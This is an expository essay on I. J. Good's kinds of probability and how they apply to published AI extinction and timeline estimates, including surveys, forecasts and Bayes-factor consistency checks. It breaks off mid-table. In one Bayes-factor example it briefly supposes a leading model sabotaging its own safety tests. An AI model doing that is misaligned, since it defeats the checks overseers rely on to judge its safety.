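# I. J. Good's Kinds of Probability and the Meaning of AI Risk Estimates

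## Good's kinds of probability

Irving John (I. J.) Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician and statistician and an early defender of Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and revises them as evidence comes in. According to *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), he earned a Cambridge doctorate in 1941 and worked as a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park, partly as the main statistician in teams under Alan Turing and others; he then did classified government work for years before joining Virginia Polytechnic Institute in 1967. Good also wrote about "ultraintelligent" machines, and once gave better than even odds that a machine would match the whole of human intellect before 2000.

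For about thirty years, Good returned to the question of what people mean when they call something probable. He thought they mean several different things, and that distinguishing these meanings was a large part of the work of a philosophy of probability. He was still reviewing the kinds of probability in *The Interface Between Statistics and Philosophy of Science* (1988).

When someone gives a p(doom) or a timeline estimate for artificial intelligence (AI), it can be unclear which kind of probability they mean. A p(doom) is a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. An AI timeline estimate is a stated probability that AI with some defined ability will exist by a given date. Someone who puts their p(doom) at 10% could be reporting a hunch, a considered judgment, what they take the evidence to support, or a chance they think really exists in the world.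 Good did not write about these estimates, and his examples are dice, cards, chess and the digits of pi.

### Four kinds, and how each can be wrong

A loaded die has some tendency to land six, say 0.22, whether or not anybody has thrown it or suspects the loading. Good uses this example in a paper reprinted in his collection *Good Thinking* (1983), and calls the tendency a physical probability. A radium atom's chance of decaying within a year is another, roughly 0.0004 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002). A statement of physical probability is wrong when its figure differs from the actual tendency. Showing that a figure for the die is probably wrong takes many throws, because a single six is possible under any of the disputed figures. In 600 throws, a fair die gives about 100 sixes and rarely strays from that by more than 20, so 132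 sixes would be strong evidence of loading, though not proof.

Psychological probability is the degree of belief a person actually has, inferred from what the person says and does. If a man tells his friends that a horse has an 80% chance of winning but will not bet on it at even money, his psychological probability is probably well below 0.8. A statement about his psychological probability is wrong if it misdescribes his belief, regardless of who wins the race. Inconsistency among his beliefs does not make the statement wrong either, because people often hold conflicting beliefs and an accurate description has to include the conflict.

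A subjective probability is a psychological probability that the person has tried to make consistent with their other judgments and with the axioms of probability. Roughly, the axioms require that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability of one or the other of two mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Someone who gives 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain has made a mistake whatever the weather, because the two must sum to 1. A subjective probability of 0.6 for rain can also be wrong as a report, if it is not what the person thinks after reflection, but a dry day does not make it wrong.

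Two people who know different things can reasonably have different subjective probabilities for the same event. Good imagines a pack of cards in which the red ones are sticky, so that a black card is more likely than a red one to end up at the bottom. A spectator who thinks the pack is ordinary gives a probability of one half that the bottom card is black, while someone who knows about the stickiness gives a higher probability.

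Logical probability is the degree of belief that a perfectly rational mind would have on given evidence, if there is exactly one such degree. It is also called credibility, which was Bertrand Russell's word. Two people with the same evidence and different numbers cannot both be right. A statement of logical probability is wrong if the evidence supports some other figure, and it also fails if the evidence fixes no figure at all. Nobody can look up the right figure. Good said that rational men do not exist, but that the idea is still useful, much as lawyers find "the reasonable man" useful. The perfect reasoner has only the evidence given and makes no mistakes with it. One reader's notes on the *Symposium on current views of subjective probability*, where Good set out these four kinds, gloss logical probability as what you would believe if you knew everything about everything. This goes too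 far, because someone who knew everything would know how the die was going to land.

Logical probability is still a demanding standard. Good considers a bet that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. For someone who does not know the digit, 0.1 is a sensible probability to bet on. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, so its logical probability must be 0 or 1, and a perfect reasoner would already have worked out which. The value 0.1 is therefore acceptable only as a subjective probability, and only until someone runs the calculation. The subjective probability then changes to 0 or 1, although nobody has made a new observation.

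Good called a probability that changes in this way, through thinking or calculation alone, a dynamic probability (he had earlier used "evolving" and "sliding"). His favourite example was chess, where a player can see the whole position but still revises the estimated chance of winning as the analysis goes deeper. Mathematicians do something similar when they decide whether a conjecture is worth trying to prove. A dynamic probability can be right for the thinking done so far and out of date an hour later. Good found it hard to see how a human's or a machine's subjective probability could be anything but dynamic.

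### The lists vary

Good never settled on one list of the kinds of probability. According to one reader's page-by-page notes on *Good Thinking*, three papers in the book classify them differently: the 1959 article "Kinds of Probability", the paper "Subjective Probability as the Measure of a Non-measurable Set", and a study of Bode's law, an old numerical rule for the planets' distances from the sun.

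| Kind | "Kinds of Probability" (1959) | Non-measurable set paper | Bode's law paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological (bare degree of belief) | yes | yes | yes |
| Subjective | yes | yes | yes |
| Multisubjective | yes | no | yes |
| Logical (credibility) | yes | yes | yes |
| Physical | yes | yes | yes |
| Tautological | yes | no | yes |
| Dynamic | no | no | yes |

The list of four kinds comes from the non-measurable set paper, though the title of the 1959 article makes it easy to credit the list to that article instead. The notes on the *Symposium* support this attribution. The 1959 list has six entries, but Good thought that the first, a bare degree of belief, hardly deserved the name of probability. That presumably explains why he speaks in the same article of "at least five" kinds. The Bode's law paper also includes the word "intuitive", which seems to be a heading for logical, subjective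 and related kinds. If so, the list has the seven kinds that Good announces.

A multisubjective probability is one on which a group of people agree or nearly agree. A tautological probability is one that is true by definition in a mathematical model, such as the probability of one half that a fair coin lands heads. Tossing a real coin cannot refute this probability; it can at most show that the coin does not fit the model.

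Good did not insist on a fixed number of kinds of probability. He compared the question to asking how many kinds of life there are, to which the answer may be two (animal and vegetable), many, or one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now distinguishes three main concepts: evidential support, an agent's degree of confidence, and a physical concept that applies to the world independently of what anyone thinks. The first and third correspond closely to Good's logical and physical probability. The second includes both what he calls psychological probability and what he calls subjective probability. His distinction is worth keeping because a number that someone blurts out may look identical to one that they have checked against the rest of their beliefs and kept.

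### The black box

Good described a procedure for turning the first sort of number into the second. The axioms of probability sit in a "black box". A person feeds in judgments, mostly comparisons of the form "this is more likely than that", because few people can honestly supply exact numbers. Good allowed a probability to have an upper and a lower value for the same reason. The box produces logical consequences of these judgments, which he called discernments. If a discernment seems reasonable to the person, it joins their body of beliefs and can be fed back into the box. If it seems absurd or contradicts a belief they already hold, they have to change at least one of the judgments they fed in.

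Suppose someone thinks that rain on Saturday is at least 70% likely, that rain on Sunday is at least 70% likely, and that the chance of rain on both days is at most 30%. Each judgment seems reasonable alone, but the three are inconsistent. The first two imply that each day has at most a 30% chance of staying dry, so the chance of at least one dry day is at most 60%, and the chance of rain on both days is at least 40%.

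The axioms do not determine which of the three the person should revise. Good left that to the person's "more mature judgment". Lowering the figure for Saturday or raising the figure for both days would restore consistency, but the two changes leave the person with different beliefs. The box also cannot produce a numerical probability for an uncertain event unless someone first puts probabilities in.

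The box may be a computer program, a tame mathematician or a habit in the person's own head. The "you" who uses it may be one person, a committee, a machine or, in Good's list, Martians. So Good can call a probability subjective without committing himself to a theory of consciousness. He wrote that the purpose of the apparatus is to make judgments more objective by checking them, so a subjective probability can't be chosen on a whim. He enjoyed the paradox that self-described subjectivists are the ones who discipline their judgments. Alluding to Gödel's theorem, he added that nobody can ever complete the checking, so a subjective probability is at best consistent as far as its owner has checked.

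### Why one kind might be enough

Good held in the 1959 article that we can get along with subjective probability alone, however many kinds of probability there are. He admitted that he was repeating this opinion "dogmatically". His reasons are scattered across several of his papers.

Good thought that physical probabilities probably exist, but that people can measure them only with the help of subjective ones. Before reading a chance off a frequency, somebody has to judge that the sequence is irregular enough and long enough. If a coin-tossing machine alternates heads and tails without end, the proportion of heads is one half, yet anyone watching can predict the next toss. A sample of 1,000 letters of English text could easily contain no z. A gambler who treated the observed frequency of zero as the true chance, and offered huge odds against a z on the next draw, would be making what Good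 regarded as an appallingly bad bet. A formula of Laplace's estimates the chance of a success as (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r successes in n trials. Here it gives 1/1002, which is much more sensible, but it assumes that every possible value of the chance was equally plausible before the count began. That assumption is also a judgment, and a person who reads English would not make it about z.

Determinism is the view that earlier states of the world fix everything that happens. If it is true, the loaded die either must land six on a particular throw or cannot, and the figure of 0.22 can only express what someone who lacks the details should expect. Good argued that we must then interpret every physical probability as a subjective probability or a credibility. If determinism is false, we may still interpret it that way but need not. A subjectivist can talk about the die's chance whether or not determinism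 is true, while someone who believes only in physical probability has to reject determinism.

Good also suspected that the methods his opponents called objective contained many undeclared judgments. A statistician chooses the model, the sample and the test, then presents the result as if it came from the data alone. Good called this sweeping the judgments under the carpet, or SUTC. When evidence is so strong that people with different initial beliefs come to nearly agree, the result looks objective, and he called it multisubjective.

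Good compared his position to the view that we know the world only through our own sensations, which does not make us solipsists or stop us talking about the world. The comparison is fair, and it also shows the limits of his argument. Every belief about whether a die is loaded depends on somebody's judgment, but the lead in a loaded die is there whatever anyone believes. Good's reasons support the claim that a person can reason entirely with subjective probabilities. They do not show that the other kinds are unreal, and he did not say they were.

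### The rival schools and Good's own code

The mathematician Richard von Mises recognised only physical probability. He defined a probability as the proportion of some result in a long and irregular sequence of trials, where irregular means that no rule for selecting trials in advance changes the proportion. An isolated hypothesis belongs to no such sequence, so he accepted Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, only where the starting probabilities were themselves physical and based on a large sample. On this view, every probability statement depends on facts outside the speaker, and events that belong to no sequence have no probability. Good pointed out that von Mises required long sequences but never said how long. Von Mises had also asserted the indeterminism his theory needs before it was fashionable, and Good wrote that he "was lucky".

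Bruno de Finetti went to the opposite extreme. *The subjective theory* relates that he in Italy and Frank Ramsey in Cambridge independently developed the subjective theory of probability at about the same time. De Finetti's slogan was that probability does not exist, by which he meant that there is no physical probability for our beliefs to match. He could still explain why people talk as if there were. If a person judges that the order of results in a series of coin tosses makes no difference to the series' probability, it follows mathematically that the person will reason as though the coin had some fixed, unknown chance of landing heads. Good admired de Finetti but saw no need to deny that physical probability exists. He suggested that if we can always use a concept as if it referred to something, we might as well call the thing real.

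John Maynard Keynes considered logical probability the fundamental kind. Ramsey's criticism of him in *Truth and Probability* starts from the observation that we claim objective validity for inferences that are only probable. Keynes explained this by a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, which he thought the mind could perceive. Ramsey replied that he could not perceive it. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys nevertheless tried to build a practical system of statistics on logical probability. Good told Banks that Jeffreys had set the initial probability of a hypothesis at one half in nearly every application in his book, because he did not want to appear subjective. Whatever his motive, choosing one half was still a judgment. But when two people who are each consistent in their own beliefs disagree about the same evidence, Keynes and Jeffreys can say that at least one of them is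 mistaken, which a pure subjectivist cannot.

Good called his own view a compromise between Keynes and Ramsey, and Satzer (2010), reviewing *Good Thinking*, likewise describes him as a moderate in the disputes between Bayesians and their opponents. Good once expressed this compromise in code, in his letter to *The American Statistician*, *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971), which lists eleven questions on which Bayesians differ. Four of the questions have two possible answers, six have three and one has four, giving 2⁴ × 3⁶ × 4 = 46,656 combinations, more than the number of professional statisticians at the time. The combinations don't include von Mises's view, because Good counted as Bayesians only people who think it usually meaningful to speak of the probability of a hypothesis.

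Good's own entry is "abcbcbccaca", and the third, seventh and eighth letters give his position on the kinds of probability. The third means that judgments of probability are only partly ordered, so a person cannot always say which of two things is more likely, although it is often simpler to pretend that probabilities are precise numbers. The seventh means that he used physical probabilities as if they existed, without philosophical commitment. (In the introduction to *Good Thinking* he goes further and calls their existence probable.) The eighth means that he thought it "mentally healthy" to regard subjective probabilities as estimates of credibilities, without being sure that credibilities really exist. A person who takes this attitude treats their number as an estimate that could be wrong, and has a reason to keep improving it even though nobody can supply the correct value. The fourth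 possible answer to the eighth question was that an international body could in principle define the credibilities, with Harold Jeffreys as chairman.

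## Finding which kind of probability an AI estimate states

Each of Good's kinds of probability can be wrong in its own way, and a reader can use that to work out which kind a p(doom) or timeline estimate states. Good left no procedure for classifying other people's published estimates. The one below has four steps, and their order matters.

1. Write out the event, the deadline and the conditions. The event may be the death of every human or some lesser catastrophe. The number may assume present policy, no regulation at all, or whatever governments end up doing.
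2. Find out whose number it is. It may be one person's, a panel's median or the output of a model.
3. Ask what would show it to be wrong.
4. Name the kind.

A psychological probability can be wrong only if the person misreports their degree of belief. A subjective probability can also be wrong if it is inconsistent with the person's other probabilities. A logical probability can be wrong if the evidence doesn't support it, and a physical probability can be wrong if it doesn't match the event's actual tendency to occur. People rarely say which kind they mean, so it is safest to assume they mean the most modest kind that fits what they wrote. For most AI estimates, that is psychological or subjective probability.

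### A figure and its headlines

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. In a post on X, quoted in Axios's *Scoop* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Millions of people were seeing such figures for the first time that week, and Axios, in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), called the odds chilling if "taken at face value".

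The face value takes some work to find. Hubinger's "it" refers to his previous sentence, that AI "could kill all humans", and CBS News (2026) combined the two in the headline *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Read literally, this is the probability of a possibility, but Hubinger plainly has no doubt about the possibility, so he must mean that AI actually kills everyone by about September 2036. Hubinger, Coxon and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, agreed with one another but were talking about slightly different events. Coxon's deadline is roughly six years earlier than Hubinger's, and Marks referred to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", a broader event, as Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

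The press also changed the estimate's conditions. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) added "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's sentence. If proper safeguards would remove the danger and the world has a 50% chance of having them, a 10% risk without safeguards is a 5% risk overall, while a 10% risk overall means a 20% risk without safeguards. The headline also turned "more than 10%" into "10%", although someone whose estimate was 60% could have written "more than 10%". According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, Hubinger did add one condition, that the danger does not come from present models.

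The word "personally" should make it clear that the estimate is Hubinger's own. The Next Web points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that it is neither a company forecast nor a measurement. Humanity's survival to 2036 would not show it to be wrong, because a little over a 10% chance of extinction leaves an almost 90% chance of survival. Hubinger works on alignment and has presumably checked the figure against many of his other beliefs, which would make it a subjective probability. But the post doesn't show how he reached the figure, so a strict reader can only classify it as a psychological probability.

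### Dates for advanced AI

An estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, is easier to classify. In an interview with Hannah Fry, he put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028 at 50%, as The Decoder reported in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Legg defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. The deadline is slightly ambiguous because "by 2028" may or may not include 2028.

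Once the deadline has passed, people will be able to check whether AGI exists, though they may first have to argue about which tasks most humans typically perform. If AGI doesn't exist by then, that won't refute Legg's 50% estimate, because he gave that outcome the same probability. He presented the estimate with a framework for thinking about AGI, so it is probably a subjective probability and not just a hunch.

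To interpret a timeline model's estimate, a reader also needs to know who chose its inputs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, simulates AI progress many times, drawing the inputs from ranges set by a forecaster. In January 2026, its range for the arrival of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, was 2027 to 2195 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Eli Lifland. (These are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so each forecaster leaves a 20% chance outside the range.) Given the inputs, the output is what Good called a tautological probability, and only a calculation error could make it wrong. It becomes Kokotajlo's subjective probability when he looks at it and accepts it. The model serves as Good's black box, and the judgments fed into it remain judgments even after 10,000 runs.

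### What a survey median is made of

The usual source for what AI researchers think is a survey from the fall of 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). It collected answers from 2,778 researchers, about 15% of those contacted. People who are optimistic about the field's potential may be more likely to answer such surveys, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon". But in November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still used the 2023 answers for comparison.

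The median, or middle, answer from the researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. Each answer is a psychological probability, because one person gave it in response to a questionnaire without first putting it through a black box. The median isn't a multisubjective probability either, because the researchers did not agree. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the mean was 16.2%. The 5% figure summarizes the researchers' opinions rather than measuring the risk itself, so a better sample or a recount could show it to be wrong, but no future event involving AI could.

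Grace and colleagues gave different people different versions of the question, which makes it possible to see how firm the answers were.

| What AI causes, in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
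| Future AI advances cause this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so a consistent person cannot think it the more likely of the two. But the people who got the narrower question gave higher answers on average. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two groups should have held similar views. The means differ by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

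Changing the wording of the question moved the dates much further. The survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave it a 50% chance by 2047. "Full automation of labor" was the point when machines could do the same for every occupation, and that forecast reached 50% only in 2116. The 69-year gap is puzzling because machines that can do every task would seem able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it, and they point out that the questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed a series about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon.

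A cleaner test in the same survey changed only the direction of the question. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave its probability at fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both formats produce points on the same curve, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already noted that respondents do not treat them as equivalent, although logically they are. Respondents who named years put the date with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

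The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies prediction, found a far bigger shift, which the blogger titotal describes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* by quoting the institute's account. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2% when the question asked for a percentage. In a follow-up, the institute first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in the X in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, the result doesn't show which change caused the drop. titotal attributes it to anchoring, the pull of whatever number a person has in mind, and adds that percentages may pull answers up just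 as odds pull them down. I suspect instead that most of these graduates had no settled degree of belief for either question to uncover. Grace and colleagues think that expertise and training in numbers might protect AI researchers from some of these effects.

The institute itself once mislabelled a survey result. It asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute presented this as the probability that experts give to rapid progress, as a critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The two numbers can differ. A member might think rapid progress 30% likely, expect 70% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 3% to choose it if it doesn't,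 and so answer 23%. Another member might give the same answer while certain that rapid progress won't happen, because they expect 23% of the panel to choose it by mistake. The institute later corrected its wording, according to an update posted under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Kauk put the general extinction question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed more closely than the human experts do, but their agreement is weak evidence because they learned from much the same texts. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably echo published polls. Good allowed the "you" who holds a subjective probability to be a machine, so under his scheme an AI system could have its own p(doom). However, the system would have to hold the number as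 a judgment and check it against others, and Kauk cautions that "model outputs are not beliefs".

### "The risk" as a fact about the world

Some estimates treat the risk as a quantity that already exists in the world and that forecasters are trying to discover. One example is Alex Bates's essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which builds on Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The report breaks the path to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps and multiplies their probabilities. Carlsmith's estimate was about 5%, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022.

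Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a similar chain of steps, with no deadline and on the assumption that someone does build AGI. The average answers for each step ranged from 57.0% to 97.2%, and their product was 18.7%. When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers together. A single very low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. About half of the products were below 3%, while around 5% were 50% or more. Bates gives 1.6% as the best estimate and concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

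In that conclusion, "more probably than not" expresses a subjective probability, and "the risk" is a physical probability of unknown size. But Bates sampled opinions, so a product of 2% shows that combining different people's estimates for different steps can produce a low forecast. That product could be the physical probability only if a randomly chosen respondent is exactly right about each step, regardless of who is right about the others, which is a lot to assume.

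Even for someone who accepts the assumption, 1.6% is the wrong number for most decisions. Take a smaller case, where the physical probability of a catastrophe is either 0.1% or 20% and a person finds the two equally likely. The person's subjective probability of the catastrophe is the average:

½ × 0.1% + ½ × 20% = 10.05%

The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two values, is only 1.4%. (Bates uses the geometric mean of the odds, which here happens to give 1.6% again.) Among 2,000 planets in this position, 1,000 of each sort, catastrophe would strike about one of the safer planets and 200 of the others, for a total of 201, or 10.05%. Someone who had planned on 1.4% would have expected 28. A safety measure that would remove the risk, at a cost equal to 5% of what the catastrophe would destroy, is worth buying at 10.05% but would look like a waste at 1.4%.

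The same arithmetic applies to the 5,000 artificial forecasts. When the draws for each step are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the mean forecast stays close to 18.7%. Bates got 1.6% by using a different summary statistic, and the simulation gave no reason to think a catastrophe less likely.

The spread does matter to someone who can find out which sort of world they live in before paying. In the small case, they would buy the measure only where the risk is 20%, and their average loss would fall from 5% of the stake to 2.55%. Bates rightly urges funders to spend more on this kind of investigation. The geometric mean of odds is also a reasonable way to combine several forecasters' opinions. If 0.1% and 20% were two people's views of one event, 1.6% might be a fair compromise.

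The trouble with "a low-risk world" is easier to see if we suppose that determinism is true, so that the physical probability of an AI catastrophe is already 0 or 1. A person whose subjective probability of one is 10% must then think it 90% likely that they live in a world with no risk, yet they have just as much reason to worry as before.

### Different numbers, different futures

Hubinger's "more than 10%" and the median researcher's 5% would contradict each other if both were values of the same physical probability. If they are degrees of belief, both can be accurate, like the two spectators' probabilities for Good's sticky pack of cards. Hubinger and the median researcher still disagree, and by more than the difference between their figures, because Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction within ten years, while the survey question included permanent disempowerment and had no deadline.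 Someone with the median researcher's outlook would give Hubinger's event a probability of at most 5%.

Other estimates disagree less than they seem to because they are about different events. The Future Fund, which ran the contest that Bates entered, gave a 15% chance of catastrophe if AGI is invented. Carlsmith's original 5% covered only catastrophe by 2070 and allowed for the possibility that nobody builds the relevant systems by then, so one person could hold both estimates. Legg gave a 50% chance that a machine will match most people at typical cognitive tasks by 2028. The 2023 survey gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, but that is a much higher bar because it requires machines that beat everyone at every task for less money.

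Policy is the condition that people most often leave out. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment was from "unimpeded" AI development. The respondents had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median answer afterward was 70%. The audience and the talk surely explain part of the gap between this figure and the researchers' 5%, but the word "unimpeded" may also explain part of it, since the researchers could assume that somebody would intervene.

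A person might put the risk at 70% if development goes unimpeded and 10% if governments intervene, and give intervention a 75% chance. Their overall probability is then 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 10%, or 25%. They could truthfully report any of these three risk estimates as their p(doom). Someone planning for their own future needs the 25%. A government deciding whether to intervene needs the 70% and the 10%, because the 25% already includes a guess about what the government will do.

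That guess is hard to make. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates of catastrophe are highly sensitive to assumptions about how institutions respond. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development, though this preference is not a forecast. Unlike an estimate about a loaded die, which cannot change the die's tendency, a published p(doom) can alarm people into changing the outcome. If they succeed, the estimate may still have been reasonable when its author gave it.

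## Checking a subjective number and stating its range

Someone who offers a p(doom) of 10% as a subjective probability accepts that it must be consistent with their other judgments, including what they would think after some future finding and when they expect powerful AI to arrive. A reader can often check this consistency with a few lines of arithmetic, which is easiest using odds.

### Odds and Bayes factors

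The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. A finding multiplies the odds by a number that statisticians call the Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

In *Weight of Evidence*, Good compares a fair die with a loaded die that lands on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and every other result multiplies them by 4/5. Turing used factors like these to break codes in 1941, and measured their logarithms in units he called decibans. Good thought that one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. If so, the difference between a p(doom) of 10% and one of 11% is too small for anyone to perceive.

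A person who puts the probability of doom at 10% might judge that a certain finding, such as a leading model having sabotaged its own safety tests, would be five times as likely if doom were coming as if it weren't. If they then see that finding, their odds must go from 1/9 to 5/9, which is a probability of about 36%. If they say they would move to 90%, at least one of their judgments has to change. To keep the 90%, they could keep the factor of five and raise their starting probability to about 64%, or keep the 10% and judge the finding 81 times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't.

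Their judgments also determine what they should think if the finding never turns up. If they expect it with a probability of 50% in a doomed world and 10% in a safe one, its absence has a Bayes factor of 5/9 and should lower their estimate from 10% to 5.8%. It is inconsistent to raise the estimate on bad news but never lower it when the bad news doesn't come.

FRI's *adversarial collab*, the data release for a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes an invented forecaster, Eve, whose p(doom) is 3%. Eve sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030, and would still say 3% after such an attack. These estimates are consistent, and they mean that Eve would not treat the attack as evidence about doom. Raising the estimate to 30% after the attack would be inconsistent, because a 15% chance of a 30% risk already contributes 4.5 percentage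 points, more than Eve's current 3%.

Bayes factors can be multiplied only if each one takes into account the evidence already used. If two independent findings each have a Bayes factor of five, the first would take a person from 10% to 36%, and the second would take them to 74%. But if the second is only another news story about the first, the person should stay at 36%. Good (2003) points out in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence* that using the same evidence again has a Bayes factor of 1.

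### The device of imaginary results

Good called this use of hypothetical findings the device of imaginary results. A person imagines some evidence, judges what they would believe after seeing it, and works backwards to what they must believe now. In *Good Thinking* he gives the device a biblical motto, "Ye priors shall be known by their posteriors," and his code in *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* records that he used it explicitly.

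The device is most useful for very small probabilities, where people have little feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. The physicist E. T. Jaynes adopted it from Good, and a forum post, *I need help*, repeats his example of a Mr Smith who might be telepathic. Suppose Smith must guess a hidden digit from 0 to 9 and cannot cheat. Each correct guess is ten times more likely from a perfect telepath than from a lucky guesser. A sceptic who would need six correct guesses in a row to reach even odds that Smith is telepathic must have started at odds of one to a million.

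The same test works on a p(doom) of one in 1,000. Someone with that estimate can imagine a series of independent warnings, each five times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't. Four warnings would raise the estimate only to 38%. If two would be enough to convince the person that the probability is 50%, their present estimate should be about 4%.

For Smith, the chance of a lucky guess is known to be one in ten. The post's author had much more trouble when he or she tried the device on the existence of Julius Caesar. An empty tomb would be some evidence against Caesar, but how much depends on how often the tombs of real rulers turn out to be empty. The author guessed 2 in 350, and could find no figure for the chance that a reliable Arab historian would leave Caesar out. Warnings about AI are more like the tomb than Smith's digits, because their probabilities aren't known. Good thought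 it was at least easier to judge a Bayes factor directly than to judge its two probabilities separately. Even so, the device can only show that a person's judgments about AI conflict, not which of them is right. A commenter on the post adds that people tend to neglect how unlikely something was to begin with. They may therefore say they are in doubt too early, which makes the starting number too high.

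### Dates and changes of mind

The probability of a catastrophe by some date cannot be higher than the probability that the AI it requires will exist by then. Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction from superintelligence by 2036, but only an 8% chance of superintelligence by 2036, has made a mistake. Raising the 8% to 20% makes the two figures consistent, but they then imply a 50% chance of extinction by 2036 if superintelligence arrives by then, which the person may not accept. The check works only for AI that the catastrophe requires. Someone who worries that terrorists will use a much weaker system to design a pathogen can consistently have a p(doom) above their probability of superintelligence.

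A person who finds one of these conflicts has to change a number even though nothing has happened in the world. This is legitimate because a subjective probability is also what Good called a dynamic probability, which thinking alone can change. It is equally legitimate to change the number after working through an argument for the first time or noticing a forgotten way for things to go wrong. A change in the question's format is not a good reason, and neither is hearing a familiar argument from a tenth person, unless that person's agreement is itself evidence. Someone who can foresee that an afternoon's thought will raise their number should raise it now.

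### Upper and lower probabilities

These checks treat a person's probability as an exact number, but Good held that such judgments are only partially ordered, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked. He compared them to judgments about food. A diner may notice no difference in quality between steak and chicken, or between chicken and lobster, and still prefer steak to lobster.

A person can find the ends of their range by comparing the catastrophe with drawing a marked ball from an urn of 100. Suppose they are sure that the catastrophe is more likely than the draw when one ball is marked and less likely when 20 are marked, but can't decide when five or ten are marked. Their lower probability is then 1% and their upper probability 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares one person's opinion to a committee whose members each have an exact probability.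 The person's lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest on the committee.

It is less clear what Good thought the range represented. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, readers usually take him to mean that people have an exact degree of belief but can't see it clearly by introspection, though he may have regarded the exact number as only a tool for calculation. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought someone could know their own mind perfectly and still rightly decline to settle on an exact number because the evidence did not justify one.

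Good measured the vagueness of such a judgment in two ways, as the upper probability minus the lower and as the upper log odds (here, the natural logarithm of the odds) minus the lower. The two measures can lead to very different conclusions about how vague a judgment is.

| Range | Width in probability | Width in log odds | Bayes factor from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
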